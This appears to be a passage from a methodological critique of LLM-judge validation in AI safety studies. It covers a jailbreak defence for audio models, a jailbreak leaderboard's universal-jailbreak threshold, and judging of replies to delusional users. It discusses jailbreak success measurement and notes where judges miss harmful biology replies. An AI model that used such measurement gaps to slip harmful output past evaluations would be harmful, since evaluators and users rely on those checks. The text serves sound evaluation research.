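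Lin and colleagues conclude that their published rates of harmful replies are upper bounds and that the benefit of their defence is, if anything, underestimated. The first conclusion is reasonable for the replies they checked, since false alarms far outnumbered misses. The second holds only if the judge makes errors at similar rates with and without the defence. Their table of errors combines both conditions, so it doesn't show whether the rates were similar.

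Other figures in the paper show that the judge's false-alarm rate varies. If the judge flagged 13.7% of harmless replies in every collection, it would flag at least about that share of any collection, even one with no harmful replies. But it flagged none of one model's replies to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and only 2.9% of another's, so its false-alarm rate on those replies must have been far below 13.7%.

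The defence could raise or lower the judge's false-alarm rate. It makes models refuse more often, and the judge tends to flag a refusal by mistake when an explanation follows it. If the extra refusals led to more false alarms, the true benefit would be larger than reported. If the defence also made refusals shorter, there would be fewer false alarms with it than without it, and the reported benefit would be too large.

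This matters less when the reported benefit is large. For Qwen2-Audio, the share of harmful replies fell from 51.6% to 10.8%. False alarms could explain the whole drop only if the judge flagged at least 46% of the harmless replies in the undefended condition, more than three times the pooled false-alarm rate, so the defence almost certainly worked on this model. For Voxtral-Mini, the share fell only from 34% to 30%. If the true rate were 25% in both conditions, false-alarm rates of 12% and 6.7% would produce the same two figures. Sampling error could also explain a gap that small.

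Lin and colleagues could test their claim without new labels by splitting the 500 replies into those with and without the defence and calculating the error rates for each group.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Timm and colleagues report error rates with intervals for each model and risk domain, so their report is the most useful of the four for judging a comparison. They also explain how they changed the human labels after comparing them with the judge's.

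At first, the judge's verdict differed from the human label on 84 of the 600 replies, so agreement was 86.0%. Reviewers then relabelled those 84 without seeing the judge's verdict or the original label. They changed 18 of the human labels, and all 18 new labels matched the judge's verdicts, which raised agreement to 89.0%.

The second look corrected mistakes in the human labels, but rechecking only the disagreements can never lower agreement, because changing a disputed yes-or-no label always makes it match the judge's. Tossing a coin for each of the 84 disputed replies would have raised agreement to about 93%. The reviewers kept 66 of the 84 labels, which is good evidence that most of the disagreements were the judge's errors.

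Nobody rechecked the 516 replies on which the judge and the first labeller had agreed. Some of those labels may also be wrong, if both made the same mistake. Including a random sample of these replies in the blind second round would have shown roughly how many. For example, if reviewers had reread 100 and changed three labels, the estimate of agreement would have fallen to about 86%. If human and automated errors are unrelated, they rarely coincide, and skipping this check causes little bias. The bias is larger when people and the judge tend to get the same replies wrong.

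After the review, the judge's miss rate was 24.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues conclude that misses do not affect comparisons between models, but the 1.7-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. The validation sample also includes only one of the leaderboard's four current models, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It does not include Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

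The miss rates also depend on how the team drew the sample. For Gemini and Grok, it chose roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies. People found harm in 21 of the 104 unflagged Gemini replies and 37 of the 102 unflagged Grok replies. If the judge flagged 10% of Gemini's replies and 50% of Grok's in the full test, weighting the sample to match would give miss rates of 66% for Gemini and 27% for Grok. The flag rates would then exaggerate the difference between the models.

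The team checked 100 random replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found none harmful. The judge's miss rate on these models is therefore unknown, but the human labels are direct evidence that the models seldom gave harmful replies in the test. The judge alone is unlikely to explain the large difference between the leaderboard's weakest and strongest models.

Misses can matter more when a study counts only results above a threshold. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if the judge records success on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain. In biology, the judge missed 33% of the harmful replies in the validation sample. If it missed a random third, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and reach the threshold less than one time in ten. The leaderboard reports no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four current models. The judge did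 record ten for Grok 4.3, so it is possible to reach the threshold. Still, the zeros in biology are weaker evidence of safety than zeros in cybersecurity, where the judge missed only 11%.

### Agreement that depends on the question

In Reese and colleagues' study, two raters independently answered the seven questions for all 64 replies, with a kappa of 0.80, and then discussed every answer on which they differed. The judges' answers played no part in choosing which labels to revisit, so this way of handling disagreements doesn't favour the judges.

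Clinicians helped write the questions, which include whether a reply validates a delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Four models each replied to the same 16 messages, which were based on published case descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed best with the consensus (kappa 0.75), followed by Qwen (0.68) and Kimi (0.56). A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. If the raters' errors were independent, each rater would agree with the truth at about √0.80, or 0.89, so even the best judge was probably less accurate than a single rater.

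Agreement varied much more between questions than between judges. For the majority vote, kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply fails to suggest professional help and 0.34 on whether it encourages or embellishes the delusion. A laboratory could reasonably use these judges to tell which model refers users to professionals more often. But if two models differed mainly in how much they encouraged delusions, the judges could easily miss the difference or rank the models in the wrong order.

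Reese and colleagues conclude that automated judging could be a viable way to assess such replies at scale, but they warn that their set of messages is small and that clinically trained raters might label better. Comparisons between models use even fewer replies, only 16 per model for each question. Even if a judge made no errors on one model's 16 replies, its true error rate on that model could be as high as 19%.
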